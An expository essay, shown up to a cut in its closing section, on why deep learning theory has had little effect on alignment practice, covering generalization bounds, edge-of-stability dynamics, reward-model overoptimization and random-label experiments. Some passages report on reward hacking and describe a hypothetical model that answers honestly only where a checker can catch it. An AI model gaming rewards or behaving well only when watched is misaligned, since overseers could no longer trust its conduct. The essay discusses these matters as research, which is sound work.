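# Why deep learning theory rarely changes alignment practice

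## Deep learning theory, alignment practice and the gap between them

Deep learning theory is the mathematical study of how neural networks train, what they represent and how well they generalize to inputs that were not in their training data. Alignment practice is the training, testing, monitoring and model inspection that developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. So far, the theory has had little visible effect on the practice. Developers mostly align a model by training it, testing it and fixing whatever went wrong, and they seldom credit a theoretical result in their published accounts of this work. Theorists and safety researchers largely agree that the effect has been small, but they disagree about why.

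### Training and generalization

A neural network is a function, $f(x;\theta)$, that turns an input $x$ into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The parameters, $\theta$, are the adjustable numbers inside the layers, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reduce a training run to four ingredients: the architecture (how the layers fit together), the data, a task expressed as a loss, and a learning rule.

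The loss $L(\theta)$ is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The standard learning rule is gradient descent, which repeats one small step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For example, a network with one parameter might have the loss $(\theta-3)^2$. If training starts at $\theta = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the slope is −6, so the first step moves $\theta$ to 0.6. The second moves it to 1.08, and later steps approach 3. With $\eta$ above 1, each step ends farther from 3 than it started, and training diverges.

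Developers of language models first run this procedure on a vast body of text, training the model to predict the next token. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen material, such as example answers, human ratings or automatically graded exercises. Much of alignment training happens during fine-tuning. In both stages, people choose the data, the architecture and a few settings, but the training process sets the parameters.

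Generalization matters for safety because training data determine behavior only on the inputs they contain, and infinitely many functions agree on those inputs while differing elsewhere. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, starts from this problem. Which of these functions a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose two models both answer every training question honestly, but one has learned a general habit of honesty and the other a habit of giving answers that a checker would accept. They look identical until they get a question that nobody can check. This kind of difference between the inputs in training and those in use is called a distribution shift, and every released model faces some.

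### What theorists try to do

The oldest branch that bears on generalization seeks guarantees. A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about large language models, give a recent example by Zakerinia and co-authors. It covers several models that share structure across related tasks. In slightly simplified notation:

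$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ell \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the compressed size of the models in bits, $N$ is the total number of training examples and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. With a million examples, $\delta$ at 5% and models that compress to 10,000 bits, the gap is at most about 6 percentage points. If the models need 10 billion bits, the bound is roughly 5,900 percentage points. Since no error rate exceeds 100%, such a bound rules nothing out, and theorists call it vacuous. The bound is tighter for models that compress well, however many parameters they have, but it still assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data.

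Other theorists give up guarantees and instead describe a simplified network exactly. In an infinite-width limit, each layer has infinitely many units, and the behavior of the whole becomes easier to calculate than that of the parts, much as the ideal gas law ignores individual molecules. In the first version of this limit, as Simon and colleagues recount, each parameter moved so little during training that the internal quantities the network computes from its input stayed fixed. The network fitted its data without feature learning, the change in those quantities that practitioners think most tasks require. Later work found a different limit, in which shrinking the last layer in proportion to the width, instead of to its square root, forces the other layers to change enough during training that the network learns features again. One result is the maximal update parameterization, a rule for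 carrying training settings from small models to large ones.

Theorists also study toy models that they can solve exactly. One is the deep linear network, a stack of layers without the nonlinear steps that give ordinary networks their power, so it can only multiply its input by a series of matrices, computing $W_L \cdots W_1 x$. It has no practical use, but in 2014 Saxe and co-authors solved its training dynamics exactly for special starting conditions. The network learns the patterns in its data one after another, strongest first. Ordinary networks often behave similarly, learning simple functions before complex ones.

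Simon and thirteen colleagues want to gather much of this under the name learning mechanics. Like physics, the theory should start from first principles, make numerical predictions that experiments can refute, and be explicit about where it breaks down. It should describe average, large-scale quantities rather than provide worst-case guarantees. One of their examples applies to the one-parameter network above, whose loss curve has a curvature of 2. Gradient descent is stable on such a curve only while the curvature stays below $2/\eta$, so training becomes unstable once $\eta$ passes 1. In real networks, the curvature typically climbs during full-batch training, which uses all the data at every step, until it reaches about $2/\eta$. It then hovers there instead of growing without limit. Later theory explains much of this behavior and closely predicts the path of the parameters.

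Simon and colleagues want the programme to provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work", reduce trial and error over training settings, and produce better tools for designing datasets. They hope a mature theory would help safety by giving regulators a clearer description of the technology they have to govern. They also hope it would let researchers test the working assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained model's behavior by its internal parts and steps. One such assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal activity. Simon and colleagues expect the ten open problems on their list to be solved over the next decade.

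### What alignment practice consists of in 2026

The best public view of alignment practice is the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model and its testing. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers tests under the company's scaling policy, cybersecurity trials, a broad alignment assessment and a model welfare assessment. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of that card, the main evidence on alignment came from pilot use, a review of reward hacking during training (scoring well without doing the task as intended), an automated behavior audit and external testing. Case studies then examined destructive actions, honesty and hallucination.

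The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 is similar. Anthropic reports how the model performed under malicious attacks while acting as an agent, including the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. When tests found weaknesses in child safety, the company addressed most of them by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and began working on a training fix for later models. According to the launch announcement, the automated alignment assessment measures misaligned behavior such as deception and cooperation with users who want to misuse the model. None of these measurements and repairs requires a theory of why training produced the behavior, though researchers might use a good one to decide which tests to run.

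Staffing looks much the same. In its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on what it calls iterative alignment, mostly in the fine-tuning teams of the large laboratories. The review's lists of safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic include groups for interpretability, oversight, robustness, control and stress-testing, but none with deep learning theory in its name. The closest is DeepMind's Causal Incentives Working Group, which applies mathematics to agents' incentives rather than to the training of networks.

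### Degrees of transfer

Whether theory has influenced this work depends on what counts as influence. Here, "transfer" means that a theoretical result changes what a safety team does, whether slightly or substantially.

Theory changes practice most plainly when it gives a team a procedure to run. One candidate in UK AISI's agenda is the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's complexity from singular learning theory. The institute asks whether tracking this number during training could predict sudden shifts in a model's honesty. If it could, a team would add it to the metrics it monitors during training.

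A result can also change a decision without a new experiment. UK AISI asks how quickly models forget safety constraints when fine-tuning continues on other data, and whether that rate has a provable upper limit. A developer could use such a limit to decide how much fine-tuning to allow before repeating a model's safety tests.

Supplying a concept is an even weaker form of transfer. Engineers who know the idea of inductive bias may design different tests from engineers who think of a model as storing its training examples, even if no theorem specifies which tests to choose. Citation ranks lowest and does not count as transfer, because the alignment paper that refers to a theoretical result would have reached the same conclusions without it.

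Theory can change how a laboratory trains models without changing its alignment practice. For example, a rule for setting the learning rate of a larger model helps the laboratory build that model, but the safety team may test it exactly as it tested smaller ones.

### Evidence that transfer is low

Even Simon and colleagues, who wrote their paper to raise confidence in deep learning theory, concede that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning" and that engineers found their training methods largely by trial and error. They list some exceptions: laws that guide how to allocate computing power, methods for transferring settings from small models to large ones, some optimizers, and methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. Only the last has an obvious use in alignment, while the first three help with building models in general.

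The safety researcher Lawrence Chan's response to that paper, *Quick Paper Review* (2026), is harsher. Chan writes that, apart from "maybe 3-4 research groups", the independent safety field long ago gave up hope of a theory that would explain deep learning, and that most academics and most people who build AI are pessimistic too. Deep learning engineers told Chan that academic learning mechanics had not been useful to them for language models. This evidence comes from conversations, and Chan gives no count of who said what. But a commenter who defended the theory as "fairly impressive" also wrote of its "sterility" with regard to frontier models, so the disagreement was about what the theory's lack of usefulness there means.

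Chan grants one success close to safety. Superposition is the packing of more concepts into a network than it has units. Simple toy models of it led to tools for separating those concepts, and at least one frontier laboratory uses variants of these tools in production. Chan argues that the mathematics was far simpler than most of what theorists publish. Under a broad definition of theory, this would be the strongest kind of transfer to practice.

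*The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)* (2026) describes how its author, who had to defend the subject on the academic job market, was asked whether theory has contributed anything to practice and whether the big laboratories care about it. The author replies that the questions are badly underspecified and that the answers are unknown.

Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 responded (*Expert Survey*, 2025). Respondents scored areas from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving the area would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether 10 million dollars over two years would bring measurable progress). An area's "promise" score was the product of its two averages, and 76 of the 105 areas had enough ratings to be ranked.

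| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 68 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 8.89 |
| Double descent and overparameterization | 74 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Implicit bias of optimization algorithms | 75 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
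| Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 76 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The bottom three areas were all standard topics of deep learning theory. (Double descent is the finding that a growing network's error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again. The loss landscape is the way the loss varies with the parameters.) The ranking is fragile because each of the four theory areas had only three raters. If one of them had scored the importance of theoretical foundations three points higher, that area would have ranked 51st instead of 68th. The two-year horizon also counts against slow research, but theory scored poorly on the importance question too, which had no deadline.

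The top-ranked area in the table, however, is forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow, which theorists of scaling would call their own subject. Its raters (three for importance, four for tractability) gave high marks to predictions a theory might one day provide, while the raters of the theoretical topics gave those topics low marks.

Counts of people are even rougher. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 604 people work full-time in technical AI safety. It lists one organization under theoretical research, the Alignment Research Center, with a staff of four. This understates the number of theorists because it lists Timaeus, which has eight people working on singular learning theory, and Simplex, which has two people, under interpretability. Adding them brings the total to 14, a little over 2% of the field. The staff figures are guesses from team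 pages, LinkedIn and published output, and they leave out university theorists who do not describe their work as safety research.

Publication counts show a similar pattern in a neighboring field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized rational agents, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Over the same years, the combined share of four more applied areas (threat modeling, robustness, defense and capability control) grew from 18% to 60%. The figures show that the fast-growing safety field put its new effort into attacking and constraining language models. However, agent foundations is distinct from deep learning theory, and its share could have shrunk even if the number of papers held steady.

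Theoretical work on alignment has nonetheless grown recently. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists a month-long course on the theory, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, a collection of computer-checked proofs and several funders. UK AISI has written an agenda for learning theory, and Gan and colleagues found enough theoretical work on alignment methods to give it a chapter of their survey. Evidence that developers use the results is much harder to find.

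Some of that evidence may exist but be unpublished, since laboratories do not disclose everything they use. System cards describe how a model behaved, but not why an engineer chose a particular learning rate or data mixture. Arb Research used only public information. Conversations like Chan's provide a little inside information, but only informally. Concepts are also harder to trace than tools, because an engineer who keeps test questions out of the training data is applying learning theory but has no reason to cite it. The evidence that little theory reaches practice is therefore fairly strong for tools and decisions that developers disclose, but weak for habits of thought.

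People have offered six explanations for the gap. Theoretical results may become usable only years after engineers have settled on a method. Theorists may study networks, data and training rules that are too unlike those behind the models developers release. Much of the theory may explain what experiments had already established, which leaves engineers nothing new to do. Theorists and safety teams may have different employers, reviewers and deadlines, so that nobody has the job of putting theoretical results into practice. The mathematics may describe averages over a whole network, while safety teams need to know what one model will do in one situation. Finally, alignment practice may not need the theory, because testing and repair work well enough without it.

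## The view that theory arrives years after practice

The most hopeful explanation for the gap is that theory lags behind practice. Engineers can adopt a training method as soon as it works, but theorists need a phenomenon to stay the same long enough for them to measure, simplify and explain it. On this view, safety teams make little use of deep learning theory because it hasn't been worked out yet, just as the first builders of steam engines had no thermodynamics to use.

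### Alchemy and steam engines

The best-known statement of this view came out of a quarrel. In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted a test-of-time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He complained that the field relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody properly understood.

Yann LeCun of Facebook called the charge insulting and wrong. LeCun wrote in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that in the history of technology, "the engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and compared criticizing engineers for lacking a theory to criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot. LeCun's explanation was that theorists study simple phenomena by default and take up complicated ones only when they have practical importance.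 LeCun also saw harm in insisting on theory first. The field abandoned neural networks for more than ten years even though they worked, in LeCun's view because researchers wanted a guarantee that training would converge.

*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about the exchange by someone who teaches cryptography, likens that field before Claude Shannon, and before Diffie and Hellman, to alchemy. People had been writing in cipher for many centuries by then, and today's designers rely on the theory.

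LeCun named five technologies that came before their theory, and the steam engine fits best. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and Watt patented a much more efficient one in 1769. Sadi Carnot's book on the limits of heat engines appeared in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and few people noticed it at first. Carnot showed that the maximum share of heat an engine can turn into work depends only on the temperatures of its hot and cold ends. In modern terms the limit is $1 - T_{\text{cold}}/T_{\text{hot}}$, with temperatures in kelvin. With a boiler at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, no engine can turn more than 26% of its heat into work, whatever fluid it runs on. An engineer who knows this will try to raise the boiler's temperature instead of looking for a better fluid than steam. Even in this case, some science came early. Watt knew the chemist Joseph Black, who had measured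 the heat needed to boil water, and people still argue over how much Black's work influenced Watt's design.

The other four examples are weaker. The telescope dates from 1608, and Kepler explained how its lenses work in 1611. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without a mathematical theory of lift, but Martin Kutta had published one the year before. Information theory arrived in 1948, half a century after Marconi's first radio transmissions, yet Maxwell had predicted radio waves in the 1860s, before anyone had produced them. Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before any electronic computer existed. Useful technology can precede its theory by three years or a century, and sometimes an essential part of the theory comes first, so these examples are no basis for predicting when a theory of deep learning will arrive.

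Simon and colleagues also use the examples of the steam engine and the airplane, and they respond to the objection that able people have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. They reply that major sciences have usually taken "at least several decades" and that the practical success of deep learning is recent. The older theory dealt with much simpler models. Some of the phenomena that now need explaining, such as the tendency of large models to develop similar internal representations, became visible only in the last few years as models were scaled up. Physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have also joined the field.

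This is a fair reply, but its strength depends on which starting date we use. Theorists have studied artificial neurons since the mid-twentieth century, but they have had only about nine years to study training networks on human comparisons, the part of deep learning closest to alignment practice.

### The edge of stability

The lag can be measured more precisely when both the finding and the theory have dates, as with the behavior of curvature during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary networks with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness, $S$, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. Textbook analysis assumes that $S$ stays below the stability threshold of $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

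In one run the learning rate was 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. When the sharpness reached 200, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little farther each time. After about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. The run then recovered, which classical theory gives no reason to expect, and the loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered near 200. When the team cut the learning rate partway through another run, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new, higher threshold. A smaller learning rate could have avoided the unstable regime, but in one comparison that took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

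Other researchers had seen parts of this from 2018 onward. A general explanation followed 18 months after the 2021 experiments, in *Self-Stabilization* (2022). Analyses of gradient descent usually approximate the loss by a quadratic, whose curvature is fixed. The explanation needs one more term. If the parameters sit a distance $x$ from a central point $\bar\theta$ along the steepest direction $u$, the gradient there is approximately

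$$\nabla L(\bar\theta) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S(\bar\theta)$$

As the parameters swing from side to side, $x$ changes sign and the middle term averages out. The last term does not, because $x^2$ is always positive, and gradient descent on that term lowers the sharpness. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a sharpness of 210, each step multiplies the swing by −1.1, so it grows about tenfold in 24 steps. The larger swing lowers the sharpness. Once the sharpness has dropped to 190, the multiplier is −0.9 and the swing dies away.

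Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, went further and predicted the whole path of training. They gave up on the individual swings and derived an equation for the average path. With a single unstable direction it reads

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(\theta)\right]$$

where $\sigma^2$, the average squared size of the swing, takes whatever value holds the sharpness at $2/\eta$. They tested such equations on six kinds of network, including transformers, and found that the predicted path generally stayed close to the real one.

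This result is impressive by the standards of the field, but it took 43 months and covers much less than what developers do. The derivation is informal and applies only to full-batch training without momentum. The calculations are feasible only for small networks, and accuracy falls at high learning rates. The derivation also takes the rise in sharpness as given, and nobody has explained why the sharpness rises. Later work is filling some of these gaps. *Edge Flow* (2026) models the swings with a separate equation, so that the sharpness can overshoot the threshold as it does in practice. By November 2026 there were enough competing models to warrant a paper on unifying them, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), whose reference list includes studies of small-batch training and of Adam, a widely used optimizer.

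### Reward-model overoptimization

The second case is much closer to alignment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Practitioners had often seen models' scores rise while their answers got worse.

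Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human and supplied the "true" reward. Its verdicts on pairs of answers served as training data for smaller proxy models. The team then optimized against each proxy in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They expressed the amount of optimization as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. The true reward followed two simple curves:

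$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Both curves rise, peak and fall. Under best-of-$n$, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and loses all its gains when KL reaches four times its value at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, this takes about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. The team fitted the best-of-$n$ curve to data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and successfully used it to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

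They had found the curves by trying different formulas, and the simplest theory did not predict them. In that theory, the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of true reward. The model would therefore improve less than its score suggests but never get worse, whereas in the experiments it did get worse.

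Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty prevents the harm depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. If such errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a model can reach any proxy score by producing a few wildly overrated answers, while its KL hardly changes and its answers are no better on average than before. If enormous errors are very rare and are independent of true quality, loosening the penalty improves the model without limit. Enormous errors seemed to be very rare in the reward models they tested. In one test, they searched for inputs that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. Producing the best one they found 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL, more than best-of-60,000 sampling, and raise the average score by only about 0.02. For the kind of reward model in use, the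 theory therefore predicted steady improvement, whereas Gao and colleagues had measured a decline. Kwa and colleagues note that their independence assumption probably fails in practice.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, came closer to the measured curve. According to their main theorem, as $n$ grows the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. For example, if answers are good between the top 10% and the top 0.1% of proxy scores, bad from there to the top one in a million, and good again beyond that, the true reward rises, falls and rises again. The single turn does follow if quality rises and falls only once as the proxy score increases, which is a plausible picture of overoptimization. They used this result to build a tuning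 method that finds the turning point, but the method needs true rewards for a sample of answers, which are expensive to collect.

Two papers from autumn 2026 supply more of the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as picking the best of many normally distributed options on the evidence of $M$ comparisons. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

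$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This accounts for the initial square-root rise, and it adds a ceiling set by the amount of data. If $p$ is 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 10%. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge very well, and a developer could use it to choose a KL budget. It describes a plateau, however, and does not derive the fall.

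*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives a fall in performance for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Sampling more answers first helps and then hurts if right answers have a higher mean proxy score but the scores of wrong answers vary more. The highest scores among wrong answers reach the highest among right ones at roughly $n^\star = e^{g^2/2}$ samples, where $g$ is the difference between the two means divided by the difference between the two spreads. If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.25, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. If the spreads differ by 0.5 instead, it is about 7.

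Engineers had made limiting KL the standard precaution before theorists could say much about where to set the limit. Empirical work also went ahead without waiting for theory. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested using several reward models together one year after the overoptimization measurements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits newer methods that train no separate reward model.

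### How long the lag has been

The table adds three pairs to these two cases. Induction heads are parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Fourier features are wave-like codes that small networks use for modular arithmetic, such as adding hours on a clock. The dates for both come from the literature that Simon and colleagues review. The last row gives dates for a method instead of a finding, and they come from Aouad and colleagues' review of earlier work.

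| Finding or method | Reported | What the theory explained | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier features | 2023 | Why networks learn them | 2023 | Under 1 year |
| Induction heads | 2021–22 | How they emerge in training | 2023 | 1–2 years |
| Edge of stability | March 2021 | Why training does not diverge (*Self-Stabilization*) | September 2022 | 1.5 years |
| Edge of stability | March 2021 | The average path of training (Cohen and colleagues) | October 2024 | 3.6 years |
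| Overoptimization | October 2022 | A single turning point (Khalaf and colleagues) | June 2025 | 2.7 years |
| Overoptimization | October 2022 | The square-root rise and its ceiling (Aouad and colleagues) | September 2026 | 3.9 years |
| Overoptimization | October 2022 | When more sampling starts to hurt (*Tail Competition*) | October 2026 | 4.0 years |
| Learning rewards from human comparisons | 2017 | How much data the method needs | 2023 | 6 years |

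These lags are much shorter than the steam engine's 112-year lag, but they are long compared with the life of a language model. Anthropic published system cards for two new models within three months in 2026. If a theory takes four years to arrive, developers may have already changed the training method it explains several times.

The table also makes theory look better than it should, because it leaves out every finding that still has no explanation. One is the rise in sharpness, which Simon and colleagues list among their open problems. In another respect the table makes theory look worse than it should, because some of the ideas existed early and it took time to connect them to language models. Aouad and colleagues trace the square-root rise to a 2016 analysis of selection bias, six years before anyone measured the curve in reward models. Gao and colleagues interpreted their results using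 a classification, published in 2018, of the ways Goodhart's law can operate.

Studies of patents trace the path in the other direction, from research to use. In *The Dual Frontier*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) traced citations among 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. Connected patents and articles were typically two to four citations apart. Most research that reaches an invention therefore does so through other people's work, which is one reason to expect a second delay after a theory appears.

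### Whether AI can shorten it

If theory is late because theorists are few and proofs are slow, AI should help. AI systems now prove research-level theorems, and some researchers are building systems specifically for machine learning theory. In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) describe a system of 23 specialized agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper. They had found that getting from a strong idea to a solid theory manuscript took on the order of a thousand prompts, when it was possible at all, and they aimed to do it with ten human interventions. AI has become much better at mathematics since they wrote this in March 2026, so the figure of a thousand is probably out of date.

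Proofs were not the main obstacle in either of the two cases above, however. The theory of central flows still rests on experiments rather than a rigorous proof. The upper bound of Aouad and colleagues takes about a page to prove. The hard part of overoptimization was finding assumptions that fit real reward models. The theorems of Kwa and colleagues did not match the measured decline, and proving them faster would not have corrected the prediction.

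AI can run experiments too, and could in principle test many sets of assumptions against data. But Abdelmoneum and colleagues point out that AI systems improve fastest when they get a quick, automatic score, and there is no such score for the value of a theory, which may become clear only years later. The questions safety teams ask are even harder to hand over to AI. For example, no person or machine can yet prove that a model that answers honestly when people can check its answers will also do so when they can't. Someone first has to turn that claim into a mathematical statement by defining honesty and describing how the unchecked questions differ from the checked ones.

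Simon and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved for some time, working with AI, and they think people will need a theory they can read to oversee AI systems at all. But AI also speeds up engineers. If new training methods arrive faster, theory could speed up too and still be just as far behind.

### Theory that has arrived and goes unused

The late arrival of theory can explain why safety teams don't use theory that doesn't exist yet, but not why they don't use the theory that does. The mechanism behind the edge of stability has been public since 2022, and exact solutions for deep linear networks since 2014. If time were the main obstacle, the oldest results would be the most widely used, and they are not.

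A defender of the view can answer that practitioners also take time to adopt a theory once it exists. Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine around Carnot's ideal cycle in the 1890s, some seventy years after Carnot's book. But without a time limit, this answer would excuse any theory that nobody uses. Adoption has also been much faster in at least one case in deep learning. The mathematics behind the maximal update parameterization dates from 2021, and by 2022 researchers had turned it into a method that saves developers money on large training runs.

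Safety teams can get nothing comparable from the theory of the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues say their equations show that the learning rate controls a penalty on sharpness, but not how that penalty affects what the network learns. The theories of overoptimization are a fairer test of the view that theory arrives late, because they concern a problem alignment teams already have and some of them produce a number a team could use. The most useful of those are only a few months old. If developers still set their KL budgets by trial and error several years from now, lack of time will no longer be a good explanation.

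## The view that theory studies settings too far from real models

Some finished theory may go unused because it describes networks that nobody builds. Theorists simplify because they could not get an answer otherwise, and many simplifications are harmless. A simplification does harm when it removes the thing people wanted to understand. This has happened at least twice in deep learning theory. Generalization bounds left out how training chooses among the functions a network can compute, and the first infinite-width limit left out feature learning. Theorists have since restored some of what was missing in both cases, with very different results.

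### Counting every function

The simplest generalization bound applies to a finite class of functions, $\mathcal{H}$. Take one function that someone fixed before seeing any data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its error on $n$ random examples is lower than its true error by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Training, however, picks a function after seeing the data, and it may pick one that merely got lucky. The bound allows for this by adding up the chances for all $|\mathcal{H}|$ functions. Setting the total equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

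$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network with one million 16-bit parameters has 16 million bits to set, so it can compute at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ functions, and $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is about 11.1 million. With 50,000 training examples, the gap is at most $\sqrt{11{,}100{,}000/100{,}000}$, or about 10.5. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Changing $\delta$ hardly matters, since $\ln(1/\delta)$ is only 3 when $\delta$ is 5%. To lower the bound to 0.1, a developer would need about 550 million examples, or a network with about 90 parameters.

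Such bounds are roughly $\sqrt{0.35\,b}$, where $b$ is the network's size in bits divided by the number of training examples. They are vacuous once $b$ passes 2.9, and in this example $b$ is 320.

The formula for the bound is simple because it holds for whatever function training produces. It depends on the size of the class and the number of examples, but not on the data itself or on gradient descent. The bound is therefore the same whether gradient descent strongly tends to find functions that generalize or those that generalize worst. It leaves out this inductive bias, which is what a safety team would most like to know about.

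Theorists knew that counting was crude, and they had subtler measures of a class's size, such as the VC dimension (the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way) and the Rademacher complexity (how well the class can fit random labels on average). In *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan recalls "cautious optimism" in early 2016 that someone would work out in what sense real networks are simple, and that useful bounds would follow.

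### Networks that fit random labels

The paper in Chan's title is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 training examples, then trained them again with the same settings after replacing every label with a random one. The table gives accuracies for runs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures).

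| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

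Random labels have no relation to the pictures, so test accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. The networks still memorized the training set almost perfectly, and took only a few times as long as they did to learn the true labels. They also fitted pictures made of noise. On ImageNet, which has about a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

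For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test error was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. The architecture, the number of examples and the training procedure were the same in both runs. A bound that depends only on those three things must therefore give the same number for both, and that number must be at least 90 points. This means that bounds based on the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity cannot explain the much smaller gap with true labels. Bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much a training method's output can change when one example is replaced, cannot explain it either, because uniform stability also does not depend on the labels.

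*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment also counts against the idea that gradient descent reaches only a simple subset of the functions a network can represent. If the reachable functions were simple, training would have failed on random labels, but it succeeded. Explicit regularization, which uses devices such as weight decay to discourage complicated solutions, also accounts for little of the networks' generalization. With both weight decay and data augmentation, the Inception network's test accuracy on true labels rose only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels, but the other CIFAR10 networks still fitted them.

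Chan admits that "killed" is an exaggeration, since the experiment did not apply to every kind of theory. It ruled out explanations of generalization that ignore the data.

### Bounds that grow with more data

One way out was to let the bound depend on the network that training had actually produced. Training on real labels might leave a network with smaller weights than training on random ones, and a bound could reward it for that. Several groups derived bounds of roughly this form:

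$$\text{gap} \lesssim \frac{(\text{product of the layers' norms}) \times (\text{distance from initialization})}{\gamma\sqrt{m}}$$

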